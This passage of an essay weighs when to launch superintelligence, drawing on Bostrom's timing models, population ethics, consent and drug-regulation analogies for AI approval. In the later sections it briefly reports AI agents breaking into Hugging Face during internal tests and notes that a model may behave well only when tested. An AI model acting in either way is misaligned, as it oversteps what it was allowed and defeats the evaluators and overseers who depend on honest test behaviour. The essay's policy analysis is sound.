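Researchers remove almost half of the risk in the first 1.3 years and less than a quarter of the remaining risk in the next five. With all three earlier adjustments, the best pause is about four months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. If researchers removed 10% of the remaining risk each year during the slower stage, instead of 5%, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would be 4.1 years.

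Most of these pauses end exactly when a stage does. Bostrom chose the stage lengths to illustrate the idea and didn't measure them, so the model gives a reason to pause until progress slows but can't be used to predict when that will happen. The pauses also end with a lot of risk remaining. In the 50% case, launching after 1.3 years still has a 26% chance of killing everybody.

If AGI is still some years away, the decision-maker may also be able to influence when it arrives. Bostrom's advice is to hurry and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally take five years to arrive, and the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year during that time. If AGI could be built immediately, the best plan in the model would be to build it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived. Building the system early helps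 because safety work advances much faster once it exists.

The second half of this advice matters a great deal. We can use the same scenario to compare four plans:

| Plan | Time until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry, then pause for 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 26% |
| Take the usual five years, then pause | 6.3 years | 20% |
| Take the usual five years, no pause | 5 years | 39% |
| Hurry, no pause | At once | 50% |

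Hurrying and then failing to pause leads to the most dangerous launch of the four. That could easily happen, since the companies and governments that win a race may have rivals close behind. Hurrying may also make AGI itself more dangerous if developers cut corners, but the model leaves this out. Bostrom admits that the time until AGI depends largely on technical difficulty and competition, and thinks the pause may be easier to control. On these assumptions, a month spent studying a finished system is worth more than a month's delay in starting to build it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model fits this advice better than Anthropic's postponement of a training run does.

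Bostrom also lets the death rate change once AGI exists. If nearly finished systems doubled the death rate by making the world more dangerous, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months. He thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better, since new medicines need years of trials.

### Models that count other losses

The best launch date depends on what people lose by waiting. Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder (2021) that weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger of other catastrophes in the meantime. If only humanity's survival matters, individual deaths during the wait, such as those from cancer, don't count. In that case, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. In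 Bostrom's formula, this amounts to replacing m0 with that risk and setting m1 to zero.

We can apply this to the same example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, using Carlsmith's round figure of 0.1% a year for non-AI catastrophes.

| What the wait puts at risk | Yearly rate | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 9.8% | 7.3 years |
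| Individual lives, at the actual death rate | 0.76% | 3.0% | 12.7 years |
| Only the survival of humanity | 0.1% | 0.4% | 21 years |

People who agree completely on how dangerous AI is and how fast researchers can make it safer can therefore disagree by more than a decade about when to launch it. But even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should not wait forever if a safe superintelligence would remove other dangers.

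In the economic model of Jones (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. This differs slightly from choosing when to launch, because the risk comes from running the AI and the planner has to choose when to stop. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

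Suppose, for example, that the AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile if people value a 10% rise in income more than avoiding a 1% chance of death. This holds as long as they value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly income. Suppose they value it at six times their income today. As they get richer, further income adds less to their wellbeing, so the multiple rises. When it reaches ten, they should stop running the AI.

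| Gain in wellbeing from each doubling of income | Run the AI for | Income at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as from the last doubling | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as from the last | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| A quarter as much as from the last | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

In the first row people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become extremely rich, and in the third they stop after little more than two years. The three rows use values of 1, 2 and 3 for what economists call relative risk aversion. (Bostrom's 0.26 is a similar measure for years of life instead of income.) Jones finds that people should accept much more total risk if AI would also lower death rates, because someone who is already rich has little use for more money but can still enjoy more years. The case for taking large risks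 with AI is therefore much stronger when it is based on medicine than when it is based on economic growth.

Houlden (2024) extends this model to include economic growth without AI and safety progress from pausing or from investment. Both additions should favour stopping sooner, or at least taking a break, since people would still get richer during a pause and the AI would be safer when they returned to it.

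Earlier work in economics supports both sides. Bostrom cites Jones (2016), who argues that rich societies may do best to hold back growth in favour of safety, because they value extra years of life more than extra goods. He also cites Aschenbrenner (2020), who argues that faster growth can improve humanity's chances in the long run even if it raises the risk for a while. In that model, we can already build weapons that could end civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and faster growth shortens this dangerous period.

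### Objections to Bostrom's models

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom is appalled that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. This happens only in the simplest version, and only if safety never improves. If the risk fell by 1% a year, the best wait would be about 31 years. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, the best choice at a 95% risk would be never to launch.

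A reader on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper raised a harder problem. If the risk stands for the expected share of people killed, as Bostrom allows, the simple model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would call the second plan monstrous, yet the first looks worse in one respect, since it would probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. This partly answers the problem, because in the first case everyone faces the same odds and nobody dies for someone else's benefit. But the reader is right that the same problem affects the later models, where the best date often leaves a risk of 20% or more.

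Other critics say that superintelligence is not the only way to live longer. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing within a few decades, and some people hope that doctors could freeze the dying and revive them later (cryonics). If either worked, people who missed an early launch would lose less. Bostrom agrees in principle. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with about the same chance of dying as they now face over ten. He also considers a death rate that falls to 0.07% as soon as AGI exists. For a starting risk of 50%, the best pause in the scenario above would then be 6.3 years instead of 1.3, or 15 years at a lower discount rate.

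The critics complain that he models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He answers that progress against ageing has been slow, and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics even though the existing technology might already work. The omission probably matters less than the critics think. If ordinary medicine merely halved the death rate, the best wait in the 20%-a-year example would rise from 7.3 to 10.3 years, which is a smaller change than using the actual death rate makes.

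The models also allow only two outcomes after a launch, a quick death or a long and healthy life. A commenter pointed out that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. If such a life would be as bad as the long and healthy one is good, each percentage point of this risk counts as much as two points of extinction risk in a model without discounting. Bostrom's risk figures would then have to be higher, and some safety work would have to address who controls the AI as well as whether anyone does.

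The most basic objection is that people want more than years of good life for themselves. In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit wrote that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. He compared leaving out these wishes to letting a planner schedule an operation without asking what the patient wants. Haggstrom expects that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

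Bostrom agrees that the patient makes the final decision, but replies that calculating the odds can still help. He also agrees that concern for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, but says that concern for parents and grandparents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly balance. AI might also help people understand the world better than they do now. He describes the narrow view as only one component of a more complete view. Haggstrom thinks this avoids responsibility, because policymakers may remember the conclusion and forget the conditions. Bostrom does state in the abstract that he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" reads like advice to the world, and he offers it as the practical conclusion for readers who want one.

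The reader who found the misprint also tested how much these other values would have to matter. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and Bostrom's death rate is unchanged, launching after eight months maximizes life expectancy, giving people an average of 1,120 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. In every case in Bostrom's table of waiting times, giving up a tenth of life expectancy delays the launch by at least four years, and giving up half delays it by at least 28.

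## Deciding whose lives count and who has agreed to the risk

Estimates of drug lag count the patients who were alive during the wait, but not the children they might have gone on to have. That is reasonable for drugs, since a late drug doesn't threaten the existence of later generations, but an AI catastrophe could. Whether a delay to AI is justified therefore depends on whether people who don't exist yet count. Counting them can lengthen the acceptable delay by a factor of millions.

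### Counting everyone who might ever live

The impersonal view counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist, depending on what we do. Bostrom (2003) worked out what this implies for slow technological progress in a short paper called *Astronomical Waste*:

1. The cluster of galaxies around us contains about ten trillion stars, and perhaps ten billion people could live around each. Every second by which humanity puts off settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives.
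2. This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.
3. But extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay loses only the first few. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The last figure is 1% of a future that would last a billion years, which is 10 million years. The result depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. It doesn't depend on the number of people around each star, because that number multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. The next table compares this calculation with the break-even rule for people alive now.

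| Who counts | Delay that one percentage point less risk is worth |
|---|---|
| People alive now, if AI would prevent half of all deaths | 2.6 years |
| Everyone, if humanity would last 10,000 more years | 100 years |
| Everyone, if humanity would last a million more years | 10,000 years |
| Everyone, if humanity would last a billion more years | 10 million years |

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare counts just as much when many others are also happy, and that a good life counts the same whenever it happens. He says these assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. But the 3% discount rate from his later timing models would cut the 10 million years to about four months.

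The argument also depends on humanity surviving for a very long time after it gets past AI. If other dangers still carried a 1% chance of extinction every century, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, and the second row of the table would apply. The hundred years in that row is still far longer than any pause under serious discussion, apart from a permanent ban.

Even on this view, waiting is dangerous. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

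### Counting only people alive now

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the distant future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person. He judges that loss comparable in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction is very important but doesn't automatically come first.

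Suppose there is at least a small chance, say 1%, that technology arrives in time to let people alive today live extremely long lives. Those people then have an enormous amount to gain, but only if they survive until it arrives. Someone who holds the person-affecting view must therefore weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and speed matters much more than it would without that chance. Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence, published 23 years later, quantify this argument.

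Some readers wondered why Bostrom, a philosopher known for worrying about future generations, had written a paper that leaves them out. He set the impersonal analysis aside for later work. In the online discussion, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might have a seat in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it is. He also argued that the person-affecting view describes actual politics better than the impersonal view, since governments spend far less on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change than on the comfort of people now alive.

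Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. On the impersonal view, the deaths of everyone alive today make almost no difference to the total. One advocate of faster AI calls this "ghastly" and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does. The usual version of the view, which adds up everybody's welfare, also implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everybody is very happy. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion.

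On the strict person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with human extinction as long as everyone now alive gets a long and happy life first. One critic in the discussion compared this view to a sociopath's outlook. That is unfair to its defenders, many of whom just think that helping people matters more than creating them. Kulveit makes a fairer objection, which is that existing people don't want the world to end.

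Many people are drawn to the person-affecting view because they feel that it is wrong to create a miserable life but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. Thomas, who tries to build a theory around this asymmetry, explains that it is difficult to combine with ordinary reasoning about probabilities. Suppose a couple's child would have a 99% chance of a happy life and a 1% chance of a miserable one. If the possible misery counts against having the child and the possible happiness counts for nothing, then neither they nor anyone else should ever have children.

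A cleverer theory won't remove these problems. In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) reports philosophers' proofs that no theory of this kind can satisfy all the conditions in certain sets, even though each condition sounds plausible. Choosing a theory therefore seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

### What to do when unsure

MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* that, where possible, people should judge each option by how good it is on each view, weighted by how likely that view is to be right. They reject acting only on the view that seems most likely to be true.

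Suppose a year's delay would cause 31 million deaths and lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If we count only people alive now, the lower risk saves 820,000 lives on average, far fewer than the 31 million lost, so the delay is clearly a mistake. But on the impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future, the lower risk is worth 10 billion lives if there might be 100 trillion such people. Someone who gives that view only a 1% chance of being right would still value the lower risk at 100 million lives, more than the delay would lose, and should choose the delay.

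Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that, in general, as the number of lives at stake grows, the method increasingly favours the choice that is best on the impersonal view, even for people who think that view is probably false. They think any honest inquirer should be uncertain about which view is right, so the result would apply to almost everyone.

It is hard to be comfortable with a method that lets a view you think is 99% likely to be wrong determine the decision. Weitzman's dismal theorem has the same problem. The method also assumes that lives can be measured in the same units on both views, which is far from obvious. In a moral parliament, the unlikely view would get 1% of the delegates, who might win minor concessions but couldn't dictate the launch date.

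The views often lead to the same decision in the near term, so there is no need to choose between them yet. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, the best wait is seven years for people alive now and 21 years for humanity's survival. Someone who can't decide between the two should accept waiting at least seven years, and can reconsider then.

The two views conflict much more when the risk is low. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, then under the same model, launching at once is best for people alive now, but waiting about 16 years is best for humanity's survival. So people who think the risk is low have more need to decide how much future generations count than people who think it is high.

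### The old, the sick and the poor

People alive today also have conflicting interests. In the same model, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, the best launch date depends on a person's chance of dying each year. Someone with a 5% chance, which is typical at around 80, would do best with a launch in 4.6 years. Someone whose chance will still be only 0.3% at launch, which is typical in the mid-forties, would do best with a launch in 17 years. A seriously ill person of any age is in a similar position to the 80-year-old, or a more urgent one.

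Bostrom adds that people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. If AI raised life expectancy only to 60 years, launching now would be better than never launching at risks of up to 67% for someone whose life became twice as good, and up to 83% for someone whose life became four times as good.

Bostrom argues that poor countries wouldn't gain from waiting, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller for the years that people now alive have left, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer. His argument assumes that the new medicine would reach poor people soon after launch. Many existing cures still don't reach them, so an early launch may be worth less to them than he suggests.

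Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this is a reason to launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and gain most from speed. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce risk by 0.38 percentage points to be justified. That figure would double to 0.76 if a planner gave the lives of those who would die waiting twice the weight of other lives.

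An 80-year-old has fewer years left than a child but has already had more, so it isn't obvious that the 80-year-old is worse off. Bostrom doesn't think years already lived should count against the old. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. By that measure, the worst off in rich countries are people now around 80, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already outlived most others. That again favours an earlier launch.

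The "full cup" view, by contrast, favors a significantly later launch. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, much as a full cup can't hold more water. If so, centuries of extra life would be worth far less than Bostrom's models assume, and the young would have the stronger claim because they have not yet had their 70 years. A failed launch could take those years from them, while the old would have little to lose either way.

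Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the pain, illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. If AI restored people's health and their friends lived on too, there would be no reason for life to lose its value at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. People asked to answer on the patients' behalf wrongly expected them to give up more. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a planner should treat an 81st year as being as urgent as an 11th. Plenty of people who reject the full cup view would still save a child before an old person.

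People's opinions also don't simply follow their interests. Haggstrom is 58, old enough to gain something from faster AI development, but he finds the case for it abhorrent, partly because he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom notes that old people may think AI is more dangerous than he does, or may care more about their grandchildren than about living longer.

### Consent

A patient who takes a risky drug usually bears most of the risk herself. Gieringer based his alternative to compulsory approval on this fact. He argued that people differ in how much risk they will accept, so a single national decision is bound to be wrong for many of them. Under his plan, companies could sell drugs labeled "NOT FDA APPROVED", and patients would sign a statement before taking the riskiest ones. He pointed out that British doctors were already prescribing thalidomide this way to women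 with Behçet's syndrome, a rare disease. The women signed a statement that they knew the danger and did not intend to become pregnant.

Gieringer allowed for an exception in a footnote. A warning label might not be enough for antibiotics, because overuse can breed resistant bacteria, which then infect people who never took the drug. Doctors already follow a similar principle with tuberculosis. They may detain a patient who is unlikely to complete treatment, to keep others from catching the disease, according to a reply published alongside Flanigan, in *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate*.

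Superintelligence would be an extreme case of this exception. If it killed everyone, it would kill people who had refused to use it, campaigned against it or never heard of it, and no label could protect them. A terminally ill patient may have a right to try an untested drug, but that doesn't give her a right to have a company launch something that might kill her neighbours.

Flanigan, a philosopher who wants patients to have access to unapproved drugs, offers what may be the best reply. Adults can agree to the risks of a drug, she writes, but "no one consents to the dangers of drug regulation". Likewise, people who die in 2029 of a disease that AI would have cured in 2028 did not agree to the delay. If a policy needed the consent of everyone it might kill, both launching and waiting would be forbidden.

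The reply shows that consent can't settle the question in favour of delay, but delaying AI is not quite like delaying a drug. Flanigan's complaint is strongest when a regulator stops an adult from taking a risk with her own life. Someone who dies waiting for superintelligence could have been saved only if other people had taken the risk too, and many of them would have refused.

The analogy with drugs therefore fails for the most dangerous systems but holds for a lot of medical AI. If a patient wants an experimental AI tool to help plan her cancer treatment, she bears the risk, and Gieringer's argument applies to the tool as well as it does to any drug. Patients' consent gives regulators a reason to be lenient with such tools even while they slow down other AI.

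### What the public wants

When a risk falls on everyone, the nearest thing to individual consent is a political decision, so public opinion matters. In the United States, it leans clearly towards caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half say the same about promoting innovation.

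These answers make it hard to claim that Americans have agreed to a race, but they don't show support for any particular delay. People can think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs, and the question about speed didn't mention that slowing down could delay cures. AP-NORC breaks the answers down by party but not by age, so we can't tell whether older people favor speed more, as their interests might suggest. The survey also covers only the United States, although a catastrophe or a cure would affect every country.

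### Killing and failing to save

Andreessen accuses people who want to slow AI of murder, which normally requires an intention to kill that they don't have. A more interesting question is whether slowing a cure kills people or only fails to save them. Most people think killing is harder to justify. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, disagree and would count the deaths the same way in either case.

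The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes puzzles that resemble a delay of AI. In one, someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to have killed the jumper. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of his income to save people in a poor village, and phones to stop the payment. He seems only to have let the villagers die, although he too actively cut off their help.

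Philosophers disagree about how to explain the difference. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count all such cases as doing harm, and Philippa Foot's followers count them all as allowing it. For Jeff McMahan, the answer depends on who provided the help, whether it needed anything more from that person, and whether it had begun to work. Matthew Hanser puts these cases in a third category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is morally about as serious as letting them die, but worse if the thing they needed belonged to somebody else.

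On McMahan's and Hanser's accounts, it matters who causes the delay. When Anthropic postpones its own training run, it holds back its own help, like the man who stops the payment. A government that forbids a willing company to build an AI is more like the person who interferes with someone else's net, and so is the FDA when it stops a company from selling a patient a drug. Some advocates of speed go further and compare a compulsory pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. But the surgeon already knows how to operate, while nobody has yet built the AI that would find the cures. The comparison also leaves out the chance that the AI would kill everyone, including people who don't need the cures, which would be a good reason to stop its development.

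Launching an AI that then kills people would count as killing them, just as a driver who runs somebody over by accident has killed them. This gives some extra weight to caution. If a death we cause counts twice as much as one we fail to prevent, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.38 to 0.19 percentage points, again assuming that AI would prevent half of all deaths. If a compulsory pause also counts as killing, the threshold goes back to 0.38. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removing a safety net somewhere between killing and failing to prevent a death. If we treat a pause the same way and give deaths from it a weight of one and a half, the threshold is about 0.28.

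## Checking whether the decision-maker leans towards delay or release

Critics of the FDA say that slow approval has caused many deaths. They think officials lean towards delay because people blame them for approving a bad drug but hardly ever for approving a good one late. Anyone who relies on such an official's judgment should allow for this bias. But companies make most of the decisions about releasing AI, and they earn money by releasing it, so they may lean towards release instead.

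### Blame for bad drugs and for late ones

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* uses an imaginary boy called Tommy to explain why drug reviewers might lean towards delay. If a new drug makes Tommy seriously ill, reporters film him in hospital, and viewers blame the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never find out. Patients can't sue FDA reviewers for negligence, but a congressional hearing can ruin a reviewer's career. A reviewer who wants to protect his reputation may therefore ask for another trial even when the drug would probably do more good than harm.

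The best-known evidence that the FDA leans towards delay comes from Henry Miller, who worked there from 1979 to 1994 and led its review of the first genetically engineered insulin. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller calls this typical. But this is one story from a man who became a leading critic of the agency, and the FDA approved the insulin in 1982, about five months after the application.

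The calculation for 25 deadly diseases is better evidence of a lean towards delay, since the customary standard of proof was too strict for 20 of them, though too lenient for the other five. But the calculation doesn't show the motive, because applying the same standard regardless of how deadly a disease is would produce the same pattern even if no reviewer feared blame.

In a competing account, *Reputation and Power*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's power comes mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance, which also limits what it can do. Delaying a drug can damage that reputation too. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he describes how investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to press the agency as a review deadline approaches. In his analysis, doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could make the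 resulting errors four times as large, or larger.

If reviewers feared only the blame for bad drugs, as the critics argue, nearly every drug would be late. If they are guarding a reputation, as Carpenter argues, drugs for organised and vocal patients should be approved quickly, and drugs for obscure diseases slowly. The very fast approval of AZT for AIDS fits Carpenter's account well, whereas the critics have to treat AIDS as an exception.

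Carpenter also points to a benefit that the critics leave out. People trust the FDA because they believe it "generally 'gets it right'", he says in Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010). A doctor who trusts the agency can prescribe a new drug without first waiting to see how other doctors' patients do. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if every suitable patient took it. If it goes on sale at once but wary doctors give it to only 60% of suitable patients for the first three years, 1,200 people die for lack of it. If a one-year review persuades every doctor to prescribe it as soon as it is approved, 1,000 die. If doctors would be wary for only two years, immediate sale would be better, with 800 deaths, so the size of this benefit depends on how wary doctors would be without the FDA.

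Carpenter is also critical of the agency. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* recounts his argument that the FDA wanted more power well before the poisonings of 1937, and that it and its allies in Congress shaped the public story of each disaster to get it. An agency that gained its powers this way has much more reason to remind people of thalidomide than of timolol.

### What companies gain and lose by releasing a model

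An AI company that releases a model earns the profit but receives only part of the benefit to users. It may also bear only part of the harm, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The next table uses invented numbers for a company worth $1 trillion. Releasing a model three months early would earn it $5 billion and give users $20 billion of benefits beyond what they pay.

| | Ordinary harm | Catastrophe |
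|---|---|---|
| Risk from early release | 10% chance of $100 billion in damage | 0.1% chance of $50 trillion in damage |
| Expected cost to the company | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected cost to everyone | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Net result for the company | −$5 billion, so it waits | +$4 billion, so it releases |
| Net result for everyone | +$15 billion, so it should release | −$25 billion, so it should wait |

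When the harm is ordinary, the company expects courts to make it pay for all the damage, so it leans towards delay, much as a drug reviewer does. In a catastrophe, the damage is fifty times the value of the company, which can't pay more than it is worth, so it leans towards release. Its managers would also die in an extinction, so they have a strong reason to be careful. But they would be weighing their own lives and fortunes rather than 8.2 billion lives. If they also expect a rival to take the same risk a month later, waiting seems to lose them customers without making anyone safer.

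In April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Mythos but did not release it, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The company later restricted what Fable 5 would say about biology and postponed a training run. It lost sales or time through these decisions, so companies do not always put speed first.

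But they don't show that the lean has gone. Hacking and biological weapons are dangers people can picture, and if an attacker used Claude, everyone would know whom to blame. Less visible dangers may get less attention. Caution can also be good for business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy.

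OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 shows more directly what a company would do if left alone. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Twelve days later, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the press reported that the government had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI wanted to release sooner, but that doesn't prove an earlier release would have been a mistake.

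Lawsuits push companies towards caution. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California was suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A month earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued the company over harms such as dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press. Such suits counter a lean towards release only for harms that leave survivors to sue and a company able to pay. They may also make companies too cautious about medical questions, since patients whom a chatbot helps have no reason to sue.

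Political pressure has pushed towards both release and delay. In May 2026 President Trump backed away from signing an order on government reviews of AI, over worries about regulation, and the one he signed on 2 June left the reviews optional (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, which took both models away from the public. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that this may have been legitimate, but worries that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over another matter and that a president could use such a power to punish some companies and favour others. Someone assessing the decision-maker could easily mistake that kind of bias for caution.

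### What an approval body would need

Congress could take the decision to release or delay advanced AI away from companies and give it to a regulator. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether this approach, called approval regulation, could work for frontier AI. They define it as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

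The testing and the veto strengthen each other. Companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would, because a poor application fails. They also behave well towards the regulator because they will soon need its permission for the next product. That second incentive should be at least as strong in AI, where the leading companies bring out new models every few months. Other conditions fit much less well:

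| What approval needs | How drugs meet it | The difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | Every pill contains the same molecule | Users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which changes its risks |
| Tests that measure the main dangers | Trials look for known harms, such as liver damage | Testers may never imagine the worst harm, and a model may behave well only during tests |
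| A regulator who can see the tests | Companies must register a drug before studying it in people | Developers disclose little and may not document their own tests |
| Little danger to the public before approval | A failed drug stays on the shelf | Thieves can steal a model, and others can build a similar one |
| Few ways round the rules | Doctors and insurers mostly keep to approved products | A laboratory can move abroad and still endanger everyone |

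If the regulator has to approve every modified version of a model, it will never clear its queue, but if it approves only the original, people will soon be using versions it never examined. Modifications also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can learn something about patients in Texas from a report of liver damage in Ohio, because patients in both states took the same molecule. A report about one version of a model may not apply to a retrained version.

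Carpenter and Ezell compare "red-teaming", in which experts try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that regulators use on banks. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but didn't test a large enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a regulator shouldn't impose the strictest possible rule just because somebody has imagined the end of the world.

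Even drug regulators have trouble enforcing tests. Companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008 five years after approval. Banks get much closer supervision, and American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Nobody supervises AI developers on anything like that scale.

The most serious mismatch between drug approval and AI is that a model can do harm before its developer seeks approval. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests inside the company, and a regulator who examined only finished models would have been too late to prevent it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring permission for large training runs or data centres. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the regulator would have much less evidence and would more often allow dangerous projects and block safe ones. Drug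 regulation suggests a compromise. A company needs the FDA's permission to begin testing a drug in people, long before it applies to sell it, and an AI regulator could similarly set conditions for containing a model while its developer studies it.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for frontier AI. The 1906 drug law let the government act only against drugs already on sale, and the FDA's present system took most of a century to develop. Some features of frontier AI also make it easier to regulate, such as the small number of leading companies and their need for huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually from lighter rules is risky if the worst harm might come early and be hard to recover from.

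An AI regulator would probably be too strict about ordinary failures because, like the FDA, it could expect blame for a visible accident but little for a cure that came late. Fear of blame is much less effective at preventing extinction, since nobody would be left to blame the regulator. A new agency would also lack the FDA's long record, so doctors and the public would at first have less confidence in its approval.

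### For and against an "FDA for AI"

Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said in 2026 that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon played this down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against the idea, citing the deaths from the late approval of beta blockers and the "invisible graveyard". It argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because the model might help with diagnosis, cyber defence and research. Big companies can pay for lawyers and survive a long wait, but start-ups and university laboratories can't. The essay also argues that requiring approval for systems that produce speech may violate the First Amendment.

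Its comparison of timescales is less convincing. It compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model typically stays current. Research and trials take up most of those years, and nobody is proposing trials of that length for AI. A 60-day test of a model that stays current for a year would take up a sixth of that year, or less if the company would have spent some of those 60 days testing anyway. The critics are still right that producing the evidence a regulator demands can delay a release far more than the regulator's final review does.

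Javorsky argues that requiring approval improves competition. A company that tests its product voluntarily falls behind rivals that don't, but when every company must test, safety is no longer a disadvantage and they compete to be better. She wants developers to carry the burden of proof and a regulator with the power to audit them, noting that Britain's AI Safety Institute had to rely on companies' cooperation. She also thinks early rules can prevent an overreaction later. Nuclear power began with few limits, she writes, and after accidents such as Chernobyl, regulators became so strict that they held back a fairly safe source of energy.

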